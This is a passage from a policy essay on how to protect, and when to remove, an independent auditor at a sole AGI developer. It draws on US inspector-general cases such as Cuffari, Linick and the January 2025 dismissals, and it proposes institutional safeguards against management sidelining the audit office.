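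The auditor would also need access to the companies that built the system, since they would hold most of the records. A consortium could copy the World Bank's Integrity Vice Presidency, which has the right to inspect the Bank's contractors.

Forethought intends the treaty to be temporary. Members would agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Waiting makes some sense, because members would understand the technology better by then. But they would probably renegotiate the auditor's protection after the project had built AGI, when the government with the most control over it would have the least need to compromise.

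## The case for keeping an auditor removable

Rules that protect an honest auditor at a sole AGI developer would protect a bad one equally well. If managers cannot dismiss an auditor who uncovers more than they want found, they probably cannot dismiss one who invents findings or sells secrets.

A chief executive who does badly can lose the job, and a president can lose an election. An auditor whom nobody can dismiss faces no comparable penalty, although her reports can end other people's careers. The constitutional argument for letting a president remove officials rests on a similar worry about unaccountable power, which applies just as much to a company or an international consortium.

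The first auditor of an AGI project might also be a poor choice. Few people know both AI and auditing, so whoever appoints the auditor might settle for someone who knows only one field, and learn a year later that she cannot tell a sound safety test from a bad one. She might favour a political party. She might also grow too close to the managers she audits, and protecting her from removal would then help them by keeping a friendly auditor in the post.

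To do her job properly, the auditor might also need access to dangerous information, including the model's weights, lists of unfixed security flaws, and ways to bypass the model's safeguards. A company that suspects an ordinary employee of leaking can cut off the employee's accounts within the hour. Agency heads abused that power when they locked out the inspectors general (IGs) in January 2025, but an organization without that power over its auditor might have to let a suspected spy keep her access while a committee reviewed the evidence.

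### Joseph Cuffari

Critics of protected auditors could point to Joseph Cuffari, the Department of Homeland Security's IG. On 2 October 2024 the Integrity Committee, a panel of mostly IGs that investigates other IGs for misconduct, sent President Biden its findings about him. According to Nextgov's *DHS IG committed ‘substantial misconduct,’ governmental watchdog finds* (2024), the committee based its findings on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning each had to be more likely true than not.

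The fullest account is *DHS Watchdog Repeatedly Misled Congress, Federal Probe Finds*, from the Project on Government Oversight, a group that campaigns for independent IGs. The committee found that Cuffari misled the Senate before it confirmed him by not disclosing that he had left an earlier job in another IG's office knowing he was under investigation. After taking office, he spent about $1.4 million on a law firm's inquiry into three of his former staff, which the committee considered retaliation for whistleblowing. He told Congress that he was a "mere witness" in that inquiry while he was trying to influence it. In 2023 his office paid one of the three, Jennifer Costello, $1.17 million to settle her retaliation claim.

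Cuffari had some grounds for complaint. The committee found that Costello had wrongly resisted his leadership and disparaged him to colleagues. His office had referred allegations against three senior employees to the committee in late 2019. In a May 2024 letter, Republican members of Congress accused the committee of failing to investigate those allegations (Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman, 2024). But the committee's staff had offered to help him find a disinterested IG's office to investigate, so he did not need to hire a law firm, whose work he then interfered with.

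The committee also passed three further allegations to Biden without investigating them. One was that Cuffari had been slow to tell Congress about deleted Secret Service text messages that might have concerned the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Members Raskin and Thompson Call for Removal of Inspector General Cuffari* (2024) explains that the committee doubted he would cooperate and did not want to delay the findings it already had. This suggests that an auditor can obstruct an investigation just as an agency can.

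The committee recommended "appropriate action, up to and including removal". POGO urged Biden to dismiss Cuffari, the DHS inspector general, but Government Executive's *Despite critical report, Biden hasn’t taken disciplinary action against DHS watchdog* (2024) reported that Biden had taken no action after two months. Cuffari was still in his post when Biden left office, and Trump kept him when he dismissed about 17 other inspectors general.

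Cuffari stayed in office because two presidents chose to keep him. Either could have removed him with 30 days' notice, and the committee had already supplied the detailed reasons that the law requires. A rule allowing removal only for cause would not have protected him. In May 2020 the House passed a bill that would have limited the removal of IGs to listed reasons, which, according to Garvey, included gross mismanagement and abuse of authority, and the committee found that Cuffari had abused his authority.

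He was still in office in December 2026, when he published findings that embarrassed the president who had kept him. The Los Angeles Times' *Watchdog finds ICE ‘weakened officer readiness’ by sharply cutting training* (2026) reports his conclusion that the department had dropped long-standing training safeguards in its hurry to hire 12,000 immigration officers. An IG with a record of misconduct can therefore still do useful work. But if Trump wanted to dismiss him for that report, he could use the 2024 misconduct findings to justify it. An unresolved misconduct finding remains available as a pretext, so whoever receives one should have a deadline for acting on it or closing the case.

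### Three other cases

Biden did act on an earlier case, dismissing Martin Dickman in the spring of 2024 after the Integrity Committee found that he had created a hostile workplace. Dickman was the IG of the Railroad Retirement Board, which pays pensions to railway workers, and had held the post for 30 years, according to The Daily Signal's *Is This Unelected Panel Targeting Trump-Appointed Inspectors General?*. As one would want, people outside his agency established the facts before the president made his decision.

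Carl Hoecker kept his job as IG of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after the Integrity Committee found that he had abused his authority and improperly questioned a subordinate about what she had told its investigators. The committee recommended discipline "including removal", according to Stabroek News' *U.S. SEC’s internal watchdog kept his job despite “serious misconduct” finding* (2021). Hoecker replied that he had acted in good faith.

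The SEC's commissioners could have removed the inspector general who audited their agency, but POGO's *Sex, Lies, and Impunity* reports that they declined to. They may have had good reasons. But managers have little incentive to replace an auditor who has a damaged reputation and owes them his job, since his successor might be harder to deal with. Letting the audited party decide on removal can therefore keep bad auditors in their jobs, in addition to putting good ones at risk.

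President Trump announced the removal of Steve Linick, the State Department's IG, in May 2020, before the department sent its allegations against him to the IGs' joint council, CIGIE. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, whom Linick was investigating, said that Linick's handling of an inquiry into a leaked draft report was a significant reason for seeking his removal. The department sent the allegations on 8 June. The CIGIE Integrity Committee (2020) answered on 29 December, more than seven months after Trump's announcement and too late to affect whether Linick kept his job.

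### Who checks the auditors

GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) gives the most thorough account of how IGs investigate one another. Besides the IGs themselves, the committee includes one representative each from the Office of Government Ethics and the FBI. A complaint against an IG or a senior member of an IG's staff goes through several steps:

1. A programme manager discards complaints that are frivolous or concern someone outside the committee's remit.
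2. The Justice Department takes any criminal allegation, and a separate agency takes complaints about illegal treatment of staff.
3. The committee decides whether to investigate what remains.
4. Another IG's office investigates, and the accused has ten days to respond to its report.
5. The committee decides whether the evidence proves misconduct. It sends its conclusions to whoever appointed the accused, and that person or body decides what to do.

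Between October 2020 and March 2025 the committee received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations. GAO examined five of the 15. The law sets a target of 150 days, but those five took between 427 and 1,246 days. The committee has only a few staff of its own and relies on IG offices willing to lend investigators. Its planned budget for fiscal year 2025 was $1.3 million, slightly less than Cuffari spent on his law firm.

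GAO also found that one manager alone decided which complaints were frivolous, although the committee's standards required a lawyer to check. None of the five files contained evidence that anyone had confirmed the investigators' independence. In four of the five cases, the committee's conclusions differed from those of the office that investigated. In one, the investigators thought an official had probably abused authority, and the committee disagreed without explaining why. Five cases are too few to represent the other ten, but CIGIE accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

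The committee's members come from the same small group of people it investigates. In April 2023 Cuffari and three others sued the committee. Their complaint, posted by the New Civil Liberties Alliance (2023), lists Gail Ennis and Robert Storch as committee members. Ennis resigned as the Social Security Administration's IG in May 2024 amid an inquiry by the same committee. Trump dismissed Storch, the Defense Department's IG, in January 2025.

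The committee also has powerful opponents, and a president who wants to control auditors can target the body that investigates them. When the White House withheld CIGIE's money in 2025, Mark Greenblatt, a former chair of the council, alleged that it was punishing the council for reviewing a Trump-appointed IG, according to CBS News. A lawyer who had represented Cuffari argued that the White House had the authority to withhold the money, and objected that CIGIE has no chain of command to the president (Daily Herald, *Trump administration moves to defund inspector general watchdog group*). In July 2026, House Republicans proposed abolishing the council (Newhouse 2026, *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*).

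Peer review checks the quality of an IG office's work, not its leader's conduct. Under government auditing standards, an outside audit organization must review each office's audit work at least every three years, and IG offices similarly review one another's investigations. The Integrity Committee assumed these reviews would sometimes cover the investigations IG offices carried out for it. Its lawyer told GAO that no office had ever notified the committee of such a review.

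The comparable check in companies is the outside assessment that the Institute of Internal Auditors requires every five years. An independent assessor can do the whole assessment or validate the auditors' self-assessment. The board should receive the full results directly from the assessor.

Both checks are better at finding careless work than bad faith. A reviewer can see that an auditor's files do not support her conclusions, but will struggle to notice an audit she chose not to start because it would have upset a friend. At a sole AGI developer, the reviewer would also have no similar audit office to compare with the auditor's.

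### Removal for proven misconduct

Letting someone other than the audited party remove an auditor for proven misconduct, such as lying, taking bribes, leaking secrets or retaliating against her staff, would address most of the worries about protecting her. She would still be accountable, but not to the managers she audits. Under this rule, the SEC's commissioners would not have decided Hoecker's future, and Pompeo's department would have had to prove its allegations against Linick before he lost his job.

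The rule does not cover an auditor who is honest but not very good. Timidity, poor judgement and a habit of choosing topics that happen to embarrass one party are not misconduct. Adding "inefficiency" to the list of causes would make it easier to remove a weak auditor, but would also give a hostile majority a vague word to use against a strong one. A single term of moderate length is probably a better remedy, because it limits a mediocre auditor's time in office without anyone having to prove mediocrity.

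Proof also takes time. If an auditor were passing model weights to a foreign government, an investigation lasting 427 days would be too slow to stop her. Someone would need the power to suspend her access immediately, and that power is easy to abuse. The outside body could limit the damage from abuse by suspending only the auditor and letting her deputy keep the office's full access, so that the audits continued.

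Even then, managers could describe an honest report as a leak. In March 2026 senators were looking into a dispute over Cuffari's classified report on covert tests of airport security, which reportedly raised serious concerns. CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report* describes an allegation that his department had forbidden him to discuss it with certain congressional committees. The department's general counsel had also warned him that telling Congress about his problems with access could amount to "bad faith". An AGI developer's auditor would need to know in advance which outsiders could lawfully receive secret findings. Otherwise, managers could use the reports she has a duty to make as evidence of misconduct.

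No procedure can make the outside body use its power. The Integrity Committee gave Biden grounds to remove Cuffari, but Biden did not remove him.

### The power to report and the power to stop

Inspectors general and company auditors can recommend changes but cannot order them. Some people might want an AGI developer's auditor to have more power, because a report may arrive too late to prevent a disaster. If the auditor could halt a training run or block a release, the case for keeping the auditor removable would be much stronger.

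| What goes wrong | If she can only report | If she can also stop work |
|---|---|---|
| She raises a false alarm | Management replies, and the board decides whom to believe | Work stops until someone overrules her |
| She misses a real danger | The board is wrongly reassured | The board is wrongly reassured |
| She dislikes the head of research | She writes an unfair report | She can refuse to let work restart until he leaves |
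| A foreign government blackmails her | It gets secrets and a misleading report | It can also halt the project when it chooses |

An auditor who can only report has to persuade someone else to act. Before acting, the board can ask for her evidence, hear management's reply and have another expert repeat the test. Because others can correct her mistakes at this stage, protecting her from removal is fairly low-risk.

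An auditor who can stop the work can do so without persuading anyone first. If hospitals and power companies relied on the developer's AI and had no other supplier, an order to shut it down could do serious harm within hours. She could also bargain with this power, for example by blocking a new model until the company promotes her allies or gives her own government early access. She would then be helping to run the project without the controls that apply to its managers. Anyone who wanted to influence the project would have a reason to choose, bribe or threaten her.

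It seems better to give the power to report safety failures and the power to halt a release to different people. If one auditor held both, a chief executive who could quickly dismiss her could also quickly lift any halt she ordered, but making her hard to remove would leave a dangerous power with one person. A well-protected auditor could instead report that a model had failed its safety tests, and a board committee or regulator, whose members others could replace more easily, could decide whether to stop the release. American law already separates these powers to some extent. After *Bowsher v. Synar*, the comptroller general kept his protection from removal by the president but lost his power over budget cuts.

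Dividing the powers slows decisions, which might matter if a release were only hours away. The auditor could have the power to delay a release for, say, three days, after which it would go ahead unless the committee extended the delay. She could still cause trouble by using this power repeatedly, so she should only be able to use it a limited number of times on the same model. The power should probably not cover systems already in use, because switching off a hospital's AI for three days could kill patients.

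## Ways to protect an audit office inside a sole AGI developer

Rules can make dismissing an auditor slow and difficult, and can ensure that management gains little from it, but they can't physically stop a management that is determined to do it.

### When removing the auditor pays

A simple model helps to compare the possible measures. It comes from no source, and its numbers are only illustrative. Removing the auditor pays if

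G > qL + Dc

where:

- G is management's gain, such as a release that goes ahead because nobody reports a failed test
- q is the chance that the outside body acts
- L is the loss the outside body can impose if it does
- D is the number of days by which the rules delay the removal
- c is what each day of delay costs management

Suppose G is 100, L is 1,000, D is 30 and c is 1, all in millions of dollars. If the outside body has a 2 percent chance of acting, management expects to lose 20 to a penalty and 30 to the delay. Removal pays because the gain of 100 exceeds this expected cost of 50. At a 10 percent chance, the expected cost is 130 and removal no longer pays. The break-even chance is 7 percent.

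| Change to the first example | Gain | Expected cost | Does removal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 + 30 = 50 | Yes |
| The outside body is more likely to act (q = 0.1) | 100 | 100 + 30 = 130 | No |
| A capable deputy takes over, so management gains less (G = 40) | 40 | 20 + 30 = 50 | No |
| The penalty is a tenth as large but almost certain (L = 100, q = 0.9) | 100 | 90 + 30 = 120 | No |

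A notice period before an auditor's removal constrains management only if the auditor keeps working during it. Two of the inspectors general (IGs) whom Trump removed in 2020 spent their 30-day notice periods on leave, so the delay probably constrained him very little.

Among other things, the model leaves out the chief executive's personal stakes. If he expects a finding to send him to prison, no fine on the company may be enough to deter him from silencing the auditor. Management also has to guess q, and may guess wrong. The terms also affect each other, because a longer delay gives the outside body more time to act.

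At a sole AGI developer, q would probably fall as governments came to depend on the company, and G would rise with the value of its systems. Measures that rely on someone choosing to punish the developer would therefore weaken as the auditor's findings became more important.

### Who decides, and for how long

An outside tribunal could decide whether management has good enough cause to dismiss the auditor, who would keep working until the tribunal ruled. Federal Reserve governors have similar protection, and Governor Lisa Cook kept working while the courts considered whether she could be removed.

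A tribunal can also make an organization follow its own rules. Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* describes a July 2026 ruling about intelligence officers whom the government wanted to dismiss because of their temporary work on diversity programmes. The officers had no right to keep their jobs, but their agencies' regulations let them seek reassignment and appeal. The appeals court enforced those rights, which the agencies had ignored. The officers had sued the day before they were due to hand in their badges, and a judge blocked the dismissals before they took effect, whereas the IGs sued 19 days after losing their posts.

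But the intelligence officers were on paid leave during the case, and an auditor on leave cannot do audits. Management could evade a tribunal by putting the auditor on leave until the tribunal ruled. It could also invent charges, or prolong the case until after the release it cared about. The tribunal would need a short deadline, and only the outside body should be able to suspend her before the ruling.

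Another option is to require several parties to consent before the head of audit can be removed, as the UN does for the head of its oversight office and Britain does for its comptroller and auditor general. Management can get around this rule by replacing the people whose consent it needs, or by offering them something they want. A chief executive who chose all the directors may control all their votes. It would be safer to require consent from people who owe their positions to different sources, such as a regulator, a director elected by small shareholders and a foreign government with a stake in the project.

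For a US state project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes requiring a board supermajority for decisions that may be irreversible, such as resuming training after a pause. She does not list removing the auditor among these decisions, but it would fit.

A single long term means the auditor never has to seek reappointment. The head of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) serves for 15 years, which is probably too long for an AGI developer because a mediocre auditor could do serious damage in that time. Five to seven years seems a reasonable compromise. Management could still wait for the term to end and leave the post empty, so the outside body could choose a successor six months before it does. Management could also offer the auditor a well-paid job afterwards. The International Monetary Fund guards against this by barring its chief evaluator from joining the regular staff.

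### Keeping the office running

If a deputy automatically takes over, as one normally does in an IG's office, management gains less by dismissing the auditor. Goldsmith notes that for some other federal posts, Congress names the acting official and leaves the president no choice. Such a rule would protect an auditor better than the IG rule, which lets the president pick a replacement from any IG office.

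Management could respond by installing a friendly deputy first. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation commentary on the 2022 reforms, this would be difficult in an IG's office because everyone below the IG was a career employee hired through a nonpolitical process. Some offices have since employed political appointees as managers. At an AGI developer, the auditor could choose her own deputies and give the outside body an ordered list of, say, five successors.

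The deputies need protection too, or management could keep dismissing them until it reached someone compliant. Many career federal employees can be removed "only for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", after notice and a chance to respond (Furman, 2026, *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*). The government argued that the Constitution let it dismiss a career prosecutor regardless. Furman warned that accepting this argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (quoted in Wagner, 2026, *Judge*).

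Whether career protection will survive is unsettled. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reported in August 2026 that an appeals court would consider Trump's attempt to dismiss two immigration judges. Even if the protection survives, it may not keep a deputy in the acting post.

Paying the office's budget in advance prevents management from cutting it in response to a finding. When Congress created a special inspector general for the 2008 bank rescue, it set aside $50 million that stayed available until spent. An AGI developer could pay several years of funding into an account that the outside body controls. Management could still withhold things that money cannot easily buy, such as security clearances or time on the developer's computers. The auditor would also need a guaranteed share of computing power, because she could not repeat a large safety test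 without it.

The head of the audit office would also need accounts and building passes that management cannot cancel alone. The developer's access system could require its security team and the outside body to separately approve any change to the audit office's permissions, and could alert the outside body to every attempted change. GAO comes closest to having this protection because it controls its own building and computers.

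Managers could leave the auditors' accounts open but move sensitive work to a system the auditors don't know about. New systems should therefore give the audit office access by default, and auditors should regularly compare the developer's total computer use with the amount used by the work they can see.

Finally, the auditor could file her findings with the outside body as she makes them. One precedent is CRITIC, the US system for urgent intelligence. According to a 1979 description that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, an automated system delivered each message to all its recipients at once, so none of them could hold it up before the others saw it.

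An auditor could send an outside body a weekly list of her open audits, along with her draft findings and any refusals of access. Technical details too dangerous to send could stay inside the developer. She would send only a digital fingerprint of the file, which the outside body could later use to check whether the file had been changed. Management might try to delay each draft with a long review for factual errors, so the auditor should send it before management comments. Dismissing her would then do little to hide what she had found.

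### Consequences that need no decision

Removing an auditor could automatically trigger disclosure. When a listed American company dismisses its external auditor, it must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements about the accounts. The former auditor then writes a letter stating whether the company's version is accurate. The rule does not cover internal auditors, but a law could set similar requirements for them.

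If management removed the auditor, an AGI developer's licence could require immediate notice to regulators in several countries. It could also suspend the developer's permission to start new training runs until the outside body confirmed that the deputy had full access and could continue the work.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar safeguard for technical dangers. Even a junior employee could halt a training run, and the project would have to show the board why it was safe to resume. Using the auditor's removal as a trigger extends her idea, and nobody appears to have tried it.

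Automatic consequences make a moderate penalty almost certain, so the developer gains less from a government's reluctance to act. But management could press the auditor to resign and then claim that it had removed nobody. A friendly regulator could also waive the suspension, or the developer could ignore it. The rule would be harder for the developer to ignore if its chip and data centre suppliers also had to enforce it.

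An auditor could also abuse the rule by resigning to halt the project, which is a power auditors should not have. Her resignation should therefore trigger only the notice, and the outside body could decide within a few days whether management had forced her out. The suspension should not affect systems already in use.

### What a vacancy costs

An AGI developer could change much more during an auditor's month-long absence than most organizations would. The nonprofit METR measures a model's "time horizon," the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that these horizons have been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, they grow by about 19 percent in 30 days and eightfold in a year, so a 16-hour horizon would become 128 hours, or more than three working weeks.

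The second column of results uses the eight months between the dismissal of the inspectors general in January 2025 and the court's refusal to reinstate them.

| Doubling time | Growth in 30 days | Growth in eight months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024) | 26% | More than sixfold | About 17-fold |
| Four months | 19% | Fourfold | Eightfold |
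| Seven months (the approximate trend for 2019–2025) | 10% | About twofold | About threefold |

These are extrapolations, and the trend may not continue. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can measure the 128-hour figure properly yet. Those tasks are also mostly software work. A longer horizon does not make a model proportionally more dangerous. Anthropic is also describing progress in its own industry.

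Even at the slowest rate in the table, time limits borrowed from government would probably be too long. If horizons doubled every four months, they would more than triple in the 210 days a president has to nominate a new IG before having to explain the delay. If the office stopped work when its head left, the next auditor would inherit findings about models the developer no longer used.

A vacancy does much less harm if a deputy keeps the audits going, but management may still prefer a temporary head who hopes for the permanent job. The outside body should therefore be able to fill the post itself if management has not agreed to a candidate within, say, 60 days.

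### The night of 24 January 2025, replayed

The table describes a hypothetical case in which all these measures had protected the IGs whom Trump dismissed by email that Friday evening. It leaves out the constitutional objections for now, and its right-hand column is inference.

| Step | What happened | What the measures would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| The email | It told the IGs that their jobs had ended immediately | The IGs keep their posts until a tribunal finds cause, and "changing priorities" is not a cause |
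| Accounts and passes | Agency heads cut them off | Congress's key-holder refuses, and the attempt itself alerts the committees |
| Work in progress | Congress had no complete record of it | The committees already hold the latest list of audits and draft findings |
| Leadership | Deputies took over, but Trump could replace them | The next person on a list filed in advance takes over if an IG cannot work |
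| The courts | A judge refused emergency relief in February and reinstatement in September | The tribunal rules within weeks, while the IGs remain at work |
| Penalty | None was automatic | Notices go out that evening, and a penalty set in advance takes effect on Monday |

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the IGs asked for emergency relief on 14 February and that Judge Ana Reyes rejected the request the same day. At a hearing in March, she was uncomfortable with letting Trump break the law without consequence, but she thought no remedy available to her would make much difference. A tribunal with the power to keep the IGs in their posts would have had an effective remedy.

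The dismissals would still have been possible with these measures. Guards could still have turned an IG away at the door, and computer staff could have disabled the second key on their agency head's orders. Trump had already ignored one legal requirement and might have ignored others. But he would have needed more people to break the rules, and Congress would have known about it that evening.

For officials in the executive branch, the limits on replacements would probably survive *Trump v. Slaughter*, but the tribunal and any requirement for Congress's consent probably would not. Funding the office in advance and lodging its findings outside also seem easier to defend, because they leave the president free to dismiss the auditor. A president could still object to sharing secret findings.

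With only those measures, all the IGs would still have lost their jobs that night, but their deputies would have had the money to continue, and Congress would have known what to ask the deputies about. A private AGI developer could not raise a comparable constitutional objection, so a legislature could impose the whole set.

### Quieter ways to remove an auditor

If dismissing the auditor would hurt management, it would look for ways to leave her in her job with little to do. It could start by cutting her budget. When the White House withheld money from the IGs' joint council in 2025, the council had to furlough 25 employees, according to Pasternak. Its acting chair had warned that whistleblowers would not be able to file anonymous complaints through the websites of 28 IG offices. The cut therefore threatened the IGs' sources of information as well as their ability to publish.

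Management can also discourage people from bringing complaints. *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025) reports that lawmakers from both parties thought moves by the administration would do this.

A reorganization is harder to challenge because it may be sensible. Gomez and colleagues describe how Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. An AGI developer could do the reverse and replace a troublesome audit team with an outside firm that hoped to sell it other services. Or it could leave the office intact and send important matters elsewhere. Pasternak cites press reports that the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency bypassed his own IG when he accused some of Trump's opponents of mortgage fraud.

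Several disputes at the Department of Homeland Security show how an agency can narrow an auditor's scope. La Opinión's *Inspector General acusa al DHS de frenar 10 investigaciones internas* (2026) gives further details of the March 2026 complaint by the department's IG, Joseph Cuffari. He wrote that the immigration enforcement agency had revoked his office's access to a database auditors had used for ten years. Kristi Noem, then the secretary, had also asked for details of all his open work, including criminal investigations, so that she could consider ending some audits. In one case, the department would release information only if his office revealed details of a criminal investigation to people who might be connected to it.

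The department disputed this version of events. According to La Raza's *El DHS bloqueó investigaciones por abusos de ICE* (2026), it replied that Cuffari had not supplied the necessary information and had gone to Congress in bad faith. Given Cuffari's earlier misconduct, his word alone should not settle the matter. An automatic record of who cancelled which account, and when, would help an outside body judge such a dispute.

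Secrecy can keep even a finished report from doing any good. Cuffari's classified report on airport security dealt with the decision to let passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. The department normally had 90 days to respond with a plan for correcting the problems, but CBS News reported that the deadline appeared to have passed without a solution. Senator Chuck Grassley said that GAO could not get the report for its own review.

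In another case, a whistleblower complained to the intelligence community's IG in May 2025. The IG did not write to the congressional intelligence committees about the complaint until February 2026, nine months later. Democrats blamed the delay on the director of national intelligence, saying she had not provided instructions on handling the secret material. Republican leaders accepted her explanation, and the complaint's credibility remains in dispute.

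Obstructing an auditor can still backfire if the auditor can speak out. Two Republican senators confronted Noem over Cuffari's complaints in March 2026, and Trump dismissed her within days. She also faced severe criticism over immigration enforcement, so the complaints may have had little to do with her dismissal.

An AGI developer's rules could attach the automatic consequences of removal to some of these moves, such as cutting the office's budget by more than 10 percent, blocking its access for five working days or changing its mandate without the outside body's consent. These thresholds are illustrative, and management could stay just below them, so the auditor should also be free to report smaller cuts directly. The outside body should include a few people who already have clearance, so that nobody needs management's permission to show them secret findings.

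### What has to come first

Measures that give power to someone outside the developer should be started earliest, because a developer that still has rivals may accept conditions it could refuse once it dominates. The examples in the table are real, but the judgements about timing are inferences.

| Measure | Closest existing example | Must it come before dominance? |
|---|---|---|
| Tribunal decides on cause | Federal Reserve governors | Yes, because it needs a law or treaty |
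| Several parties must consent | UN oversight office | Yes, because outsiders must already have a vote |
| One long term | GAO | Preferably, but a later start still helps |
| Automatic succession | US inspectors general | Preferably, with the list held outside |
| Budget paid in advance | Special inspector general for the 2008 bank rescue | Yes, because the money must leave management's control |
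| Access that needs two keys | GAO's control of its own building and computers | Yes, because management would resist adding it later |
| Findings lodged outside | CRITIC | It should start with the first audit |
| Automatic consequences | Notice when a listed company dismisses its external auditor | Yes, because the developer could later refuse them |

A company that adopts these rules in its own charter should also have the most important ones written into a law, a licence or a contract with its suppliers, so that it cannot repeal them on its own.

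The outside body should also practise responding to an auditor's dismissal. The State Department runs exercises in which staff try to deliver a simulated CRITIC message in less than ten minutes. An AGI developer could hold a similar drill once a year, with managers pretending to dismiss the auditor on a Friday evening. Regulators could then check whether the notice arrived, whether the deputy's account worked and whether anyone answered the phone.
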